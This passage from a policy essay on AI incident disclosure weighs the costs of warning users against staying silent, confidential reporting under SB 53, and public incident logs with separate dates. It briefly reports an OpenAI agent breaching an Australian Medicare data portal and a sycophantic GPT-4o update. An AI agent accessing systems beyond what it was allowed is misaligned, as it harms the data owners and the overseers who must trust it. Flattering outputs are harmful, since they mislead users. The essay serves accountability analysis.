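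This last point can outweigh the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people have strong claims worth $10,000 each. If the company publishes a frank notice, it loses half of the cases and pays $5 million. If it stays silent, it loses only 30%, but another 1,000 people are harmed, and it pays $6 million. At these rates, silence costs more than the notice once it leads to about 667 further injuries. If the internal record comes out and the company loses half of the 2,000 cases anyway, silence costs $10 million.

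This reasoning works best for serious injuries, because people sue over them. Someone who ended a friendship on a flattering chatbot's advice will probably never make a claim, so fear of lawsuits gives a developer little reason to warn about the most common harm. Regulators can press for notices in such cases without proving that a particular person was injured. Georgetown Law (2025) argues for real-time disclosure of safety data, with consistent criteria and long-term measurements, so the public can judge whether harms are declining.

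Confidential reporting is a compromise. California exempts SB 53 incident reports from its public records law, which makes candor less risky for developers but leaves users uninformed. Developers could also send users a brief notice with the dates, the behavior and what to check, and publish the analysis of causes later. The notice would tell users what they most urgently need to know and give plaintiffs less to quote.

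### A public log of incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most from May or June, Fortune reported that month. This resembles the public log the attorneys general had asked for, although they wanted one for sycophantic and delusional outputs. A log lets outsiders see whether the same behavior recurs, which is harder when a company describes each case in a separate statement.

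One of the agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to the Australian publication Information Age (November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of about three months far exceeded the deadlines in New York's law (72 hours) and California's (15 days), but those laws would probably not have applied to a breach that injured nobody. Notifying the victim was also simpler than it would be in a case of sycophancy, because OpenAI could contact a single organization without searching anyone's conversations.

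Readers can judge such a delay only if the log gives separate dates for when the behavior occurred, when the developer noticed it, when it told the people affected, and when it published the entry. A long gap before the developer noticed the behavior suggests poor monitoring, while a gap between noticing it and telling those affected suggests that the company hesitated or was still investigating. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives most of these dates, along with the cause and the remedy. To serve as a log entry, it would also need the measured rate of sycophancy before, during and after the faulty update, and the number of people who used that update.
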